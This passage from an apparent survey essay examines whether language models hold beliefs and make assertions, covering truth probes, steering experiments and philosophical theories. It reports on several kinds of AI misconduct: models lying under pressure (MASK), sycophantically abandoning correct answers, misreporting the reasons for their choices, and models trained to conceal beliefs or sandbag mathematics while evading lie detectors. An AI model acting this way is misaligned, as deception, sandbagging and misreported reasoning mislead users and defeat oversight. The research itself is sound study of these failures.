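Marks and Tegmark asked models to label statements about Spanish words as TRUE or FALSE, and shifted the activations at the end of each statement. A score of 0 meant the shift changed nothing, and 1 meant the model labelled false statements TRUE as confidently as it normally labels true ones. For one direction, they used statements about cities and their negations, and subtracted the average activation for false statements from the average for true ones. In LLaMA-2-13B, this direction scored 0.85 for making the model label false statements TRUE, and 0.97 for making it label true statements FALSE. A probe fitted to the same data scored only 0.33 and 0.52, so two directions can classify statements about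 equally well but differ greatly in how much they change the model's labels.

One of their control experiments makes these results harder to interpret. They built a direction from text with no factual claims, half of it ending in the most probable token and half in the hundredth most probable. Probes trained on this text were poor at classifying statements in general, yet shifting activations along the averaged direction scored 0.70 and 0.54. True translations are usually also probable, so a shift towards probable text may look like a shift towards truth. Successful steering shows that a direction affects the output, which isn't enough to establish what the direction represents.

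Ying and colleagues steered Llama-3.1-8B on 1,024 factual questions and measured the log ratio of the probabilities of a correct and an incorrect answer. Steering along domain-specific directions raised it by 0.05 on average, and steering along the general direction lowered it by 0.07. These effects are small. If a model gives "Canberra" a probability of 0.80 and "Sydney" 0.12, a rise of 0.05 in the log ratio increases the ratio from 6.7 to 7.0. The effect was smallest where the model initially favoured the wrong answer, so steering mostly strengthened answers that were already right.

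The general direction may have done badly because it mixes factual truth with sycophancy, while the questions tested only facts. Marks and Tegmark may have found large effects because they asked the model to judge a given statement, whereas Ying and colleagues measured which answer it would produce. A signal can strongly affect how a model judges statements while having little effect on the answers it produces.

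### Rival readings

A probe learns to reproduce its labels, and many properties could explain the same labels. Armstrong and colleagues compared activations for a question with its correct answer and for the question alone. The resulting direction was very consistent, but in Gemma-2-2B it identified the correct option only 27.6% of the time. It mostly represented the presence of an answer. A direction from comparing correct with incorrect answers identified the correct option 66.5% of the time.

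Labels also depend on what researchers count as true. Ying and colleagues label the sentence about Frodo true. *Epistemic Familiarity is Associated With Belief Stability in Large Language Models* (2025) classifies "The city of Bikini Bottom is located in the Pacific Ocean", which is true in a cartoon, as neither true nor false. *The Trilemma of Truth in Large Language Models* (2025) adds a third category for statements about places that don't exist anywhere, such as "The city of Staakess is located in Soldovadago". A probe with only two categories also scores that sentence, so a score doesn't show that the sentence has a truth value.

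**Agreement with common text.** Marks and Tegmark accept that their simple, uncontroversial statements cannot separate what is true from what people commonly believe. The experiment described earlier with false documents about baking temperatures does separate them, and the signal followed the text. A long record of people asserting a claim also seems to shift the signal toward true, even after science has rejected the claim. After role-play training, the false claims that historical figures would have believed averaged 0.43 on Sturgeon and colleagues' scale from false (0) to true (1). Training had added only 0.05, so these claims must have averaged about 0.38 beforehand, well above ordinary falsehoods.

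"Agreement with text" must include agreement with what the training data implies, as well as what it repeats. Few documents say both that Paris is in France and that Dortmund is in Germany, but probes classify such combinations almost perfectly. Text is the model's only source for facts like a country's capital, but a model can work out an equation that nobody has written down. Calculation would therefore be the best place to find a signal of truth that doesn't depend on what people have written, but Poulis and colleagues found the signal weak there. One-operation equations with numbers below 100 did give a clear signal, but many of them probably occur in training text.

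Negated sentences separate truth from plausibility, if plausibility means string probability. After "The city of Paris is not in", LLaMA-2-70B gives "France" the highest probability of any country, which makes the sentence false. Across negated translations, a sentence's truth had a correlation of −0.89 with its log probability. Probes trained on merely probable text did worse than chance on sets like this, while probes trained on statements and their negations did well, so the signal is not just string probability.

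A claim can also sound plausible because it fits what people expect. The test on surprising truths described earlier separates this kind of plausibility from truth, but only in the models' answers. Running the same test with a truth direction would be valuable.

**Truth within a fiction.** The transfer from facts about the world to facts about Frodo suggests that one signal covers both, but it doesn't show what happens when they conflict. Lampinen, Li and colleagues (2026) come closer to testing this in *Linear representations in language models can change dramatically over a conversation*. Using Gemma 3 27B and yes-or-no questions, they subtracted the incorrect answer's score along a "factuality" direction from the correct answer's score for each question. A positive total means that the direction ranks the answers correctly overall. A science-fiction story placed before the questions and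 clearly presented as fiction changed the scores much less than a role-play conversation did. So when a claim is true only in a story, the signal mostly still follows the real-world facts.

Lampinen and colleagues told the model that it was "opposite day" and that it should give the opposite of the real answer. After this instruction and two examples, the ranking reversed, and incorrect answers to basic science questions scored higher on "factuality" than correct ones. They suspected that the direction had measured which response was appropriate, so they fitted a new one using examples with and without the instruction.

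The new direction still reversed during role-play. In one conversation, the model appears to describe the spiritual power of chakras and then calls itself a god. True and false answers to questions about the conversation's topic swapped positions along the direction, while answers about general science mostly kept theirs. The same thing happened when the model was only given a script written by another model. When the script was an argument between two models over whether they were conscious, the answers' scores swung back and forth as the speaker changed.

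Other work also finds that probe results depend on what the model is about to defend or do. *Not One Belief* (2026) fits a probe to a model's first answer and applies it unchanged after the user replies. In Qwen2.5-7B, the probe's output changes with the answer that the model keeps. Ying and colleagues cite experiments in which researchers told a model to deceive, and the probes' output followed the instructed answer. The older result for UnifiedQA was the opposite, but the misleading context in that experiment only listed wrong answers and did not instruct the model to give more of them.

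These rivals to truth can also be hard to tell apart from one another:

| Pair | Evidence that separates them |
|---|---|
| Common text and plausibility | Marks and Tegmark's negated sentences, whose most probable ending often contradicts what texts say. Probes trained with negations follow the text. |
| Common text and fiction | Lampinen and colleagues' science-fiction story. The signal moves only weakly towards the story. |
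| Common text and user's expectation | Opposite day. The original direction follows the instruction. |
| Fiction and user's expectation | Partial. Role-play, where the user expects answers in character, shifts the signal more than a story does, but the conversations differ in other ways too. |
| Plausibility and user's expectation | None of these experiments. Once a conversation has set up opposite day, the expected answer is also the probable one. |
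| Plausibility and fiction | None of these experiments. |

The last pair would be easy to test with a story that makes some unlikely claims true and some likely ones false. For example, the story could move Australia's capital to Alice Springs but mention Sydney on every page. If the signal measures plausibility in context, "The capital of Australia is Sydney" should gain more than "The capital of Australia is Alice Springs". If it measures truth within the story, only the Alice Springs sentence should gain.

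## Whether a model believes anything

*Are language models rational?* considers an argument that language models have beliefs and finds it too simple. A model can name the capital of almost any country, so people naturally say that it knows these facts, and philosophers almost universally accept that knowing something involves believing it. But a hiker can learn from tracks in the snow which animals passed in the night, even though the snow knows nothing about animals. A model could likewise store information from which its users learn where the Australian Parliament meets, without believing anything.

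A state can represent the world without being a belief, since people also represent things when they imagine or suppose them. Hofweber and colleagues therefore grant that a model's internal states represent the world, and ask whether any of them is related to truth in the way beliefs are.

### The argument from belief's aim

Philosophers often say that belief aims at truth. Hofweber and colleagues use this idea to argue that a model has no beliefs if pretraining is all the training it has had:

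1. If a state is a belief, being false is enough to make it defective.
2. An internal state of a pretrained model is defective only if it makes the model worse at predicting its training text.
3. Being false is not enough to make the model worse at this.
4. Therefore, no internal state of a pretrained model is a belief.

If nearly every training document named Sydney as Australia's capital, a model would lower its loss by representing Sydney as the capital, even though that is false.

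The argument still applies if the model forms a world model, an internal representation of the things its training text describes. An accurate world model will usually help with prediction, but a simpler and less accurate one might sometimes help more. For example, the rule that heavy things fall faster might make everyday descriptions of falling objects easier to predict than correct physics would. A state that encoded this rule would be false but would still serve its function of helping to predict text.

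Hofweber and colleagues limit their conclusion to pretrained models. If raters reward truthful answers in post-training, the model's states can acquire truth as a standard and so become beliefs. Connecting the model to a camera could have the same effect, because its states would then respond to what is in front of the camera. Pretraining alone might be enough if developers chose the training text because it was true, but not if the text just happened to be true, since the standard depends on what the states are supposed to do.

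Under this last condition, if two developers pretrained identical models on the same encyclopedia, one because it is accurate and the other because it is free, only the first developer's model could have beliefs. But the two models would give exactly the same answers, so having beliefs would make no difference to how the first model behaves.

### Raters, evolution and what a model is for

Raters can only reward what they *believe* to be true, so post-training may not make truth itself the standard for a model's states. Hofweber and colleagues mention this objection, along with a similar one about cameras, which register only how things look. They resolve neither objection, and point out that philosophers have the same difficulty with human perception.

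The objection seems to prove too much. If a pupil gets good marks only for answers her teacher believes, and the teacher is wrong, the pupil's belief is still defective because the marks were meant to reward knowledge. Similarly, if developers ask raters to reward accuracy, a rater who approves a falsehood has made a mistake by the developers' standard. This reply doesn't work when raters prefer agreeable answers, because training then strengthens whatever helps to please the user, and a false state that does so has not failed.

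In *Standards for Belief Representations in LLMs*, Herrmann and Levinstein (2024) compare training with evolution. Natural selection favours whatever helps organisms pass on their genes, yet people track the truth about many things as a by-product. Herrmann and Levinstein conclude that a model could likewise track truth as a means of predicting text. Hofweber and colleagues can accept this, because their argument concerns what a model's states are supposed to do.

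But the comparison also makes their second premise harder to defend. An ancestor who took every rustle in the grass for a snake may have outlived her neighbours, but her belief was false, and so defective, whenever there was no snake. Natural selection alone therefore does not set the standard for human beliefs, and Hofweber and colleagues need a reason to think that pretraining alone sets the standard for a model's states.

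They could say that human beliefs usually helped people survive *by* being true, just as hearts help by pumping blood, and that this makes truth the function of beliefs. A pretrained model's states might get this function too if they lower the loss by being true. However, the loss depends only on text, so their function could be to agree with what people write, whether or not it is true. People, by contrast, have to deal with actual snakes. The comparison with evolution therefore weakens the second premise but doesn't establish that truth is the standard for a pretrained model's states.

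*Doing without etiological functions in AI metasemantics* (2026) proposes settling the matter without looking at training. It replaces functions that come from a system's history with "deployment functions", which depend on what people design, deploy or use the system to do. A chatbot that a company deploys to answer factual questions has the function of answering them, even if it was trained only to predict text. The function of a part of the system is whatever it does to contribute to that overall purpose.

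According to the proposal, a part can have a function even if the engineers don't know what it does. Roman concrete lasts unusually well in seawater because some of its minerals form plate-like structures that resist fractures. No Roman knew this, but forming those structures would still count as the minerals' function, because it helped the concrete do what the Romans wanted. An activation that carries information about capital cities could have a function in the same way, and it would misrepresent the world if it led the chatbot to name Sydney as the capital of Australia.

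The proposal is about what internal states represent, but one could extend it to belief. The second premise would then be false of any model that people use to answer factual questions. This fits how researchers work, since they usually want to explain how a model performs its present task. The drawback is that the standard for judging a state would change whenever the model was put to a different use. If one company used a pretrained model to answer questions and another used it to write fiction, the same activation would be defective in one product but not the other. Human beliefs don't work like this. A novelist who is paid to make things up is still mistaken if she thinks Sydney is the capital of Australia.

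### Four standards for a belief-like representation

Herrmann and Levinstein set aside the question of purpose and ask what an internal state must do for it to be useful to call it a belief. Researchers can test which of two claims a person thinks is more likely by offering a choice between a dollar if the first is true and a dollar if the second is. A model cannot receive the dollar and may not want it. But researchers can read and change a model's activations far more easily than a person's brain. Herrmann and Levinstein therefore propose four standards for an internal state, which it can meet to varying degrees.

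Accuracy requires the state to be right about most of what the model should know. If a model has beliefs, their truth should help explain why it performs so well. The test questions must have settled answers. Similarly, someone learning to interpret an unknown language would assume that its speakers are right about whether it is raining, but would not assume this about monetary policy. The direction in Gemma-2-2B that mostly represented the presence of an answer fails this standard.

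One could require the state to be reasonable given the model's training, rather than accurate. The model trained on false documents about baking had, in a sense, good reason for its mistake. Herrmann and Levinstein prefer accuracy because it is easier to test and better explains success, but they accept that reasonableness may be a better standard for models trained on specially made text.

Coherence requires the state to treat related sentences consistently. The state should give opposite results for a sentence and its negation, and the same result for "The cup is to the right of the dog" and "The dog is to the left of the cup". This consistency should also extend to combinations such as "Paris is in France and Proust was a French author". The early probes that failed on statements containing "not" do not meet this standard. On a set of common facts, adding negated sentences cut their accuracy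 from over 80% to between 40% and 60%.

Uniformity requires that researchers can read the state the same way on every subject. A direction fails if it separates true from false statements about numbers but not about cities, or if it reverses from one subject to another. Herrmann and Levinstein admit that this standard is partly for researchers' benefit. A model could track truth piecemeal, and so have beliefs in a sense, without a single representation of them. Better tools could also reveal a uniformity that present methods miss. Failing this standard is therefore weaker evidence against belief than failing one of the others.

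The use condition requires the model to rely on the state when it produces text. Information that a probe can read but the model does not rely on fails this condition, because changing it would not change the output. Herrmann and Levinstein imagine a test in which a model is asked which of two similar record players, one at $50 and one at $75, someone should buy to save money. Researchers shift the activation for "75 is bigger than 50" towards falsity. If the model then recommends the $75 player because it is cheaper, it was using that state.

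Tests of this kind are easier for grammar. If someone changes a model's representation of "People" from plural to singular, the model should predict "is" instead of "are". But the right effect of changing a belief depends on the model's goal, since true beliefs are as useful for deceiving people as for informing them.

Herrmann and Levinstein think no single standard for belief is enough, because properties other than truth can satisfy it. For instance, "most Westerners believe this" and "this is true and easy to check online" agree with truth on nearly every settled question one could use as a test.

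Of the criteria for belief, truth directions best meet accuracy. Their coherence depends on the layer, because they handle negation poorly in early layers. They are fairly uniform across simple statements, but not across lies. The evidence that models use them is mixed, since steering strongly affected how models labelled a given statement but barely affected their answers to factual questions.

By these standards, models have something belief-like when they judge simple statements. There is much weaker evidence that the same state guides whatever else they write. Role-play can also reverse the signal, so the state may not be stable. Herrmann and Levinstein leave open whether beliefs must be stable over time, but suggest that one could reasonably expect some stability within a single conversation.

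### Representations, dispositions and interpretations

Not everyone thinks a belief has to be an internal state that a probe could find. According to *The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge* (2026), no theory of belief is universally accepted. The main disagreement is over how much having a belief depends on what happens inside the believer.

Representational theories of belief require an internal state with the right content and role. Herrmann and Levinstein offer their standards as a practical guide, but the standards suit this kind of theory.

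Dispositional theories define belief by what someone would do in various circumstances. *AI Wellbeing* (2025) quotes the philosopher Robert Stalnaker's version, in which believing something means being disposed to act in ways that would tend to satisfy one's desires if that belief and one's other beliefs were true. If Jill wants to visit Parliament and believes that it is in Canberra, she will tend to buy a ticket to Canberra. Other versions add dispositions to have further thoughts or conscious experiences. A version that requires conscious experiences would exclude models that have none, regardless of how they behave.

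Interpretive theories explain belief in terms of how an observer could predict a system's actions. In Simon Goldstein and Harvey Lederman's formulation, a system has certain beliefs and desires if and only if one can predict its actions well enough by assuming that it has them and is rational.

Suppose two chatbots would give the same answers in every possible conversation, but one uses a single internal state that meets all four standards and the other uses millions of unrelated rules. On a representational theory, only the first has beliefs, at least of the ordinary kind. Either both have beliefs or neither does on an interpretive theory, or on one based only on dispositions to act.

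Theories that infer beliefs from behaviour have trouble with a chatbot that outputs "The capital of Australia is Sydney". The chatbot might believe this and want to inform the user, or it might believe that the capital is Canberra and want to mislead. Both combinations of belief and desire predict the same sentence. To choose between them, an observer needs to see what the chatbot does in other situations, such as planning a trip to Australia's Parliament.

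*AI Wellbeing* concludes that, on almost all the theories it considers, "language agents" can have beliefs. These agents are programs that use a language model to choose actions. Lederman and Mahowald (2024), in *Bibliotechnism, the Novel Reference Problem, and the Attitudes of LLMs*, reach a related conclusion from the name "Marion Starlight", which GPT-4 invented. They argue that if a system has whatever beliefs, desires and intentions best explain its behaviour, then a model's ability to refer to someone by a new name is some reason to think that it has such attitudes. Goldstein and Levinstein (2024) write in *Does ChatGPT Have a Mind?* that the alternative to a model having beliefs is that talk of its beliefs is at best "an elaborate metaphor". Researchers can test whether such talk predicts what models do.

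### Sixteen questions about one fact

Smolin and Wilder (2026), in *Beliefs and Behavior in Language Models*, tested whether a single degree of belief could account for a model's answers to many different questions. They gave nine models 500 cases in each of three settings. In the first, the model had medical data about a patient who might have chronic kidney disease. The second was the game Werewolf, in which one player has a secret role that the others try to discover. In the third, the model read about a social science experiment and had to say which of two groups would have the higher average result.

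For every case, the models answered 16 separate prompts. Three asked how likely the fact in question was, and 13 asked for a decision, such as whether to test the patient. Some of the decisions came with rules that sound different but require the same choices:

- act if the probability is above one third;
- treat a missed case as twice as bad as a false alarm;
- accept a bet that wins 2 points if the fact holds and loses 1 if it does not.

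Smolin and Wilder then assumed that each case has one hidden number z, between 0 and 1, which stands for the model's degree of belief. The probability of a positive decision is

σ(α + β ln(z/(1 − z))),

where α and β are fixed for each prompt and β is positive, so that a stronger belief always makes the decision more likely. Suppose that β is 4 and α is 2.77. The model then acts 6% of the time when z is 0.2, half the time when z is one third and 94% of the time when z is 0.5. This is close to following the rule of acting above one third.

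After fitting α and β on one set of cases, Smolin and Wilder estimated z for new cases from some of the answers and predicted the rest. They measured how often the predictions put cases in the right order, on the same scale as an AUROC. Predictions for the most capable models scored between 0.8 and 0.95, and those for weaker models scored much lower. Giving each case two hidden numbers instead of one did not detectably improve the predictions. For the best models, the predictions remained accurate when the fitting had left out a way of framing the decision or a whole setting.

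When a capable model was asked for a probability, the number it wrote down predicted its decisions over 90% as well as all the other answers combined. This partly answers the worry that stated percentages have no established connection with credences. Weaker models' decisions also depended on the framing, and these models often required a higher probability to take a bet than to follow an equivalent rule. Of the three models that Smolin and Wilder examined in this way, OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Terra was the strongest and came closest to treating the framings alike.

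The test was hard enough that the weaker models did badly on it. But a simple program that looked up each patient's risk in a table and applied the stated rule would pass the medical part perfectly. An interpretive theorist could say that this program has a degree of belief, but only about kidneys, or that it is too narrow to have beliefs. A representational theorist would need to know whether one state in the network produces all 16 answers or the network works out each answer afresh from the same evidence, and the result doesn't show which. Smolin and Wilder accept that a sceptic could agree with all their findings and still deny that models have beliefs.

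### Stated and inferred reasons

Freedman and Toni (2026), in *Superficial Beliefs in LLM Decision-Making*, tested whether models could identify what had driven their own choices. They used four model families, each with and without extended reasoning. Every problem offered two options, such as two drugs, each rated low, medium or high on four attributes. The model had to choose an option and name the attribute that mattered most.

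Freedman and Toni used 400 problems in each subject to estimate how much weight a model gave to each attribute. Suppose the weights are 1.2 for efficacy, 1.0 for safety, 0.5 for durability and 0.4 for adherence (how reliably patients take the drug). Drug A is one level better on efficacy, two levels better on durability and one level worse on safety, and the drugs are equal on adherence. Efficacy then contributes 1.2, durability 1.0, safety −1.0 and adherence 0, for a total of 1.2. If the model has no general preference for the first option, it should choose drug A with probability σ(1.2), or 0.77. Efficacy contributes most, so it is the inferred reason for the choice.

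On 100 new problems in each subject, the weights predicted 80.4% of the choices. The attribute the model named matched the inferred one only 61.0% of the time. In some mismatches, the two attributes were nearly tied, like efficacy and durability in the example. When the leading attribute was well ahead of the next, the mismatch rate fell to 11%. Models almost never named an irrelevant attribute, such as the symmetry of the packaging.

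Freedman and Toni also examined 314 cases in which the inferred attribute differed from the one the model named. Removing the inferred attribute changed the model's choice in 59.2% of these cases, while removing the named one changed it in 36.0%. The weights were therefore often a better guide to the choice than the model's own account.

They interpret the results using Eric Schwitzgebel's superficialism, which holds that belief consists of stable patterns in outward behaviour and related dispositions, whatever the underlying mechanism. They claim to have found only a weak form of belief, confined to a particular kind of decision. Even this claim may be too strong, because a tendency to choose efficacy over safety seems at least as much like a preference as a belief. The mismatch does not prove that beliefs are absent, since people can also be wrong about their own reasons, but it does show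 that asking a model why it chose something is a poor way to find out.

### Lies and hidden beliefs

On a common definition, lying requires a speaker to say something she believes to be false, so anyone who tests lie detectors on models has to decide what the models believe. *The MASK Benchmark* (Ren, Agarwal and colleagues, 2025) defines a model's belief by its behaviour, as the answer it gives consistently when nothing in the prompt pressures it to lie. The researchers asked each question three times neutrally and counted a contradictory answer under pressure as a lie. Across ten well-known models of the time, the share of cases in which a model lied ranged from 26.6% for Claude 3.7 Sonnet to 63.0% for Grok 2. Models trained with more computing power had more accurate beliefs but were not more honest.

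This definition, like the definition of credence by assent, fails for a model that has learned to deny something in every conversation. Cooney, Africa and Irving (2026), in *Did you lie?*, consider a model trained to claim that the sky is green. The model may still believe that the sky is blue, may have come to believe that it is green, or may have learned to produce the words as a kind of reflex. They surveyed seven families of models that other researchers had trained to hide something, and found little evidence that most of them had the beliefs they were supposed to be lying about.

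Cooney and colleagues at the UK's AI Security Institute therefore trained 13 models whose hidden beliefs they could check. All of them write out their reasoning before they answer. One learned to treat the user as female but deny having any information about the user's gender. When a user asks it to translate "Yesterday I went to the bakery" into French, it writes in its reasoning that the user is a woman and then uses "je suis allée", with the feminine ending. When the user asks what gender they are, it writes in its reasoning that it should hide the user's gender, and answers that it has no such information.

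The training examples included written reasoning, so the model might have learned only to write such sentences. To check this, Cooney and colleagues used new tasks in which the user's gender mattered but the prompt did not ask about it. Models based on Qwen 3.5 27B acted on the belief in 60% of cases, and those based on Qwen 3.6 27B in 78%. Other models were trained to do badly on mathematics questions in English, and on 94% of new questions they reasoned about doing so.

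Three of the four lie detectors did much worse on these models than on models prompted to lie. The table gives medians. Balanced accuracy is the average of the share of lies caught and the share of honest answers passed, so 0.5 is chance.

| Detector | Balanced accuracy, prompted lies | Balanced accuracy, trained lies | AUROC, prompted lies | AUROC, trained lies |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Probe on the model's reply | 0.85 | 0.52 | 0.91 | 0.75 |
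| Probe on its answer to "did you lie?" | 0.81 | 0.65 | 0.87 | 0.75 |
| Classifier using its answers to unrelated questions | 0.85 | 0.50 | 0.93 | 0.62 |

The two probes still ranked lies above honest answers fairly often, so accuracy fell partly because the cut-off was no longer in the right place. The probe on the reply and the classifier also did badly when a prompt, instead of training, made a model hide the user's gender, so part of their difficulty was with this kind of lie. The "did you lie?" probe did well on the prompted version, which suggests that training made the lie harder for it to detect.

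The fourth detector was another language model that read the reasoning as well as the answer. It had a balanced accuracy of 0.82 on the trained models, but Cooney and colleagues had kept only answers whose reasoning revealed the hidden belief, which gave this detector an advantage. They describe a circularity that is hard to avoid, because showing that a lie detector works requires already knowing what the model believes, and finding that out is itself a form of lie detection. Tests can therefore include only lies that some method can already expose.

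It is also unclear whether these models believe what they hide. Their training examples came from a model that was following a description of the hidden behaviour. A translator told to assume a female speaker would also write "allée", without believing anything about the speaker. The new tasks show that the state guides the model's output, as Herrmann and Levinstein's standard of use requires, but a supposition can also guide output. One test would be to have the user mention that he is a man, which should change a belief but could leave a supposition in place.

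### The network or the character

*Talking About Large Language Models* (Shanahan, 2022) separates the bare model, which predicts text, from the larger system that holds a conversation. If the bare model can be said to know anything, it knows which words tend to follow which. Knowing that "Burundi" is likely to come after "The country to the south of Rwanda is" differs from knowing that Burundi is south of Rwanda. If they were the same, Shanahan argues, knowing that "little" follows "Twinkle, twinkle" would mean knowing that twinkle twinkle little, which makes no sense.

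It makes sense to ask whether the whole system has beliefs. Shanahan argues that a simple question-answering system does not, because it cannot settle whether something is true as people do, by going to look, consulting a book or arguing with others. He did not rule out beliefs in more complex systems, and many current ones can search the web, run programs and correct their answers when the results contradict them. These abilities meet part of his objection, though such systems still depend largely on what people have written.

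Herrmann and Levinstein object that Shanahan, in his argument about the bare model, infers how a system works from its training objective. In *Still "Talking About Large Language Models"*, Shanahan (2024) replies to readers who thought he was saying that models are only sequence predictors. He rejects that view and explains that he was writing about how people use and misuse words like "know".

*Role-Play with Large Language Models* (2023), by Shanahan and colleagues, offers a way to talk about a chatbot's beliefs without assuming that the model itself believes anything. A chatbot plays a character, and users can describe that character's beliefs as they would those of a character in a play. Shanahan and colleagues compare the chatbot more to an improviser than to an actor with a script, because it does not commit to one character in advance. At each point in a conversation, a range of characters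 would fit what has come before, and each further reply narrows that range.

Suppose a chatbot says it has thought of an animal and answers questions about it. If the user regenerates the last reply several times, the animal may be a fox in one run and an otter in another. On the role-play view, a character thinking of a fox and a character thinking of an otter both fitted the conversation up to then, so it would be wrong to say that the chatbot had been thinking of a fox all along. The same would apply to a belief that the conversation had not yet settled.

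The comparison with acting is not entirely clear, because actors have beliefs of their own. An actor playing a man who is convinced that Sydney is the capital of Australia may know that it is Canberra. If a network plays characters in this sense, it should also have its own beliefs. If it has none, "role-play" means something different from what actors do. Dung and Thormann (2026) find that researchers use the word in many different and potentially contradictory ways, and describe the different accounts of deception as role-play that result.

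Experiments on truth directions give mixed evidence on whether a model playing a character keeps something like an actor's own view. Training a model to answer as Darwin hardly changed its truth signal, as one would expect if it did. In the role-play conversations with Gemma 3 27B, however, the signal followed the character.

Another criticism of the role-play view comes from a reader named Simon, in a comment on the pauldfr Substack. He suggests that people turn to role-play because they want one set of beliefs for the whole model and cannot find it. He would instead assign beliefs to separate agents, roughly one for each conversation. Chalmers proposes something similar in *What We Talk to When We Talk to Language Models*, arguing that users talk to a virtual entity tied to the memory of a conversation, not to an abstract model or the hardware it runs on. He calls this entity's states "quasi-beliefs",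 which leaves open whether they are genuine beliefs.

Smolin and Wilder measured how much a model's answers depend on the conversation before them. They had two models reason about each case in five separate runs, then asked for a probability five times after each piece of reasoning. Across 30 cases in each setting, about half of the variation in a model's answers to the same case came from which piece of reasoning preceded them. Answers that followed one piece of reasoning still helped predict decisions that followed another, but answers and decisions usually matched better when they followed the same reasoning.

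For a fact like the capital of Australia, it makes little difference whether we attribute the belief to the network or to the conversation, because a good model will answer "Canberra" in nearly any ordinary conversation. The choice matters more for a conclusion the model reaches by reasoning, such as who the werewolf is in a game of Werewolf. Another run of the same network may accuse a different player, so if anything holds that belief, it is the network in one particular conversation.

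## Whether a model can assert

Someone can say "The capital of Australia is Canberra" without asserting it. They might be testing a microphone, reading aloud from a worksheet, quoting a minister's speech, or putting the words after "if". The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry on assertion (2021) describes asserting as claiming that something is the case. None of these speakers makes that claim with the sentence, even though the words have their usual content.

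*Cooperative Speech, Semantic Competence, and AI* (Almotahari 2025) borrows the philosopher Edward Craig's distinction between informants, who tell us things, and indicators, which we learn things from by observing them. A clock is an indicator, since people learn the time from it although it doesn't assert the time. A person can be both at once. For example, a colleague may tell you that she spent the weekend indoors when you can see from her sunburn that she didn't. If a chatbot is only an indicator, it asserts nothing, though its output about Canberra can still be true and useful.

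Chatbot output looks like assertion. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy distinguishes the surface properties by which listeners recognise an assertion, such as the indicative mood, from the deep properties that make it one. Chatbots routinely produce indicative sentences, so the dispute is about whether their output also has the deep properties, and philosophers disagree about what those are.

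### What asserting involves

On one account, to assert something is to express a belief. This would explain why it is absurd to say "It is raining, but I don't believe that it is", an example made famous by the philosopher G. E. Moore. Both halves can be true, since it can rain without the speaker believing it. But by asserting the first half, the speaker presents herself as having a belief that she then denies having. If she reads "It is raining" off a worksheet and adds that she doesn't believe it, the absurdity disappears. Expressing a belief can't require having it, since liars assert things they don't believe.

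Other accounts appeal to the speaker's intentions. On an account based on the philosopher Paul Grice's work, Jill asserts to Jack that Canberra is the capital if she intends him to believe it, intends him to recognise that intention, and intends his recognition to be part of why he believes it. The third intention distinguishes telling from planting evidence. If Jill leaves an atlas open on Jack's desk, he may form the belief without thinking of her.

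A different approach defines assertion by a rule. Cappelen and Dever (2021), in *Making AI Intelligible*, list several candidates, including that one must assert only what is true, only what one has warrant for, or only what one knows. A quiz contestant who correctly guesses "Canberra" satisfies the truth rule but breaks the knowledge rule. Her answer is still an assertion because the rule applies to it, just as a footballer who commits a foul is still playing football.

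Marsili (2024), in *The definition of assertion*, describes an influential view on which asserting a proposition commits the speaker to its truth. If Jill asserts that Canberra is the capital, others can expect her to give her reasons, defend the claim against reasonable challenges, avoid contradicting it a moment later, and retract it if it turns out to be unsupported. Schlangen (2025) adds, in a keynote lecture, that something counts as a commitment only if breaking it can have consequences, from mild annoyance to loss of status or freedom.

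### The case for chatbot assertion

In *Chatting with Bots*, Williams and Bayne (2024) collect three reasons to think that chatbots assert, but they ultimately don't accept that chatbots fully do so.

First, informing people is arguably part of what chatbots are for. People use them because their output is right often enough, which helps explain why chatbots continue to exist. Similarly, many accounts of assertion hold that assertions aim at truth or have the function of giving hearers true beliefs.

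Chatbots also seem to do different things with their sentences, such as asking questions, giving warnings, quoting and playing games. The answer "Sydney" is an error if a user asks for Australia's capital, but not if she asks for a wrong option for a quiz question about it. People who complain that models present falsehoods as facts assume that only some output presents things as facts.

The third reason is how chatbots respond to challenges. If a user objects that the capital must be Sydney, a chatbot will usually explain why it is Canberra, and if a user finds a real mistake, it will usually correct it. This looks like keeping the commitments that come with an assertion. However, the experiments on sycophantic lying showed that chatbots also abandon correct answers when a user just insists. Giving up a claim without being shown a problem with it doesn't honour a commitment to defend it.

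In a passage that Almotahari quotes, Ori Freiman and Boaz Miller compare an airport employee who announces a gate change over a loudspeaker with a computer that produces the same announcement over the same loudspeaker. If the employee makes an assertion, they ask, why doesn't the computer? The message has the same function and sounds the same to passengers, who learn from it in the same way.

The comparison is a problem for anyone who thinks the difference is obvious, but it may also apply to too many things. A departure board that shows the new gate has the same function, and passengers learn from it in much the same way. Freiman and Miller seem willing to accept many such cases. According to Williams and Bayne, they count even a digital timestamp on a photograph as a kind of testimony. Anyone who wants to include chatbots but exclude timestamps has to rely on the chatbots' flexible behaviour,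 which the loudspeaker lacks.

### Understanding, belief and intention

A person who recites a sentence in a language she doesn't know asserts nothing, so asserting seems to require understanding. Critics doubt that a system trained only on text could understand words like "red", "feathery" or "sad".

Williams and Bayne reply that understanding comes in degrees and that many concepts don't depend much on the senses. Blind people partly understand "red", and nobody understands "infinity" by seeing it. Many leading models also now process images and sound. The reply works well for the running example, that Canberra is the capital of Australia. Most people who assert this have never been to Canberra, and they understand "capital" largely by knowing what it implies, such as that the national government sits there. The objection has more force against a chatbot's remarks about what lavender smells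 like.

Another objection is that asserting requires attitudes that chatbots lack. The philosopher Bernard Williams wrote in 1973 that our concept of assertion depends on the idea that a speaker can decide to say something whether or not it reflects what she believes. A liar doesn't believe what she asserts, so the requirement must be that a speaker is *able* to have beliefs about the matter. Whether models meet this requirement depends on the theory of belief, and the evidence that they have belief-like states is stronger when they judge simple statements than when they write text.

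Asserting may also require intentions. Williams and Bayne cite experiments by Eric Todd and colleagues, who found compact internal states that correspond to tasks, such as naming a country's capital or translating from English into Spanish. By changing these states, they could start or interrupt the task across many prompts. Such states guide what a model does, as intentions do. But someone can intend to name a capital without intending to inform anyone, as a quiz writer does, whereas a tour guide intends both.

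Almotahari thinks objections of this kind may settle only a dispute about words. Someone who grants that chatbots have no beliefs or intentions could call their output "quasi-assertion" and maintain that it passes on knowledge the way a person's word does. A better objection would have to show that the output doesn't pass on knowledge in that way.

### Awareness of other minds

If asserting requires an intention about what a listener will believe, the speaker needs some grasp of what beliefs are. Psychologists call the ability to attribute mental states to others a theory of mind. Tiehen (2026), in *LLMs Lack a Theory of Mind and So Can't Perform Speech Acts*, argues that language models cannot have one:

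1. No system can learn about causes from statistical associations alone, unless it starts with some causal assumptions.
2. Language models learn only from statistical associations and start with no causal assumptions.
3. So language models do not understand causation.
4. Understanding beliefs and intentions requires understanding what causes them and what they cause.
5. So language models do not understand beliefs or intentions.
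6. To assert something is to intend to cause a belief in a listener through the listener's recognition of that intention.
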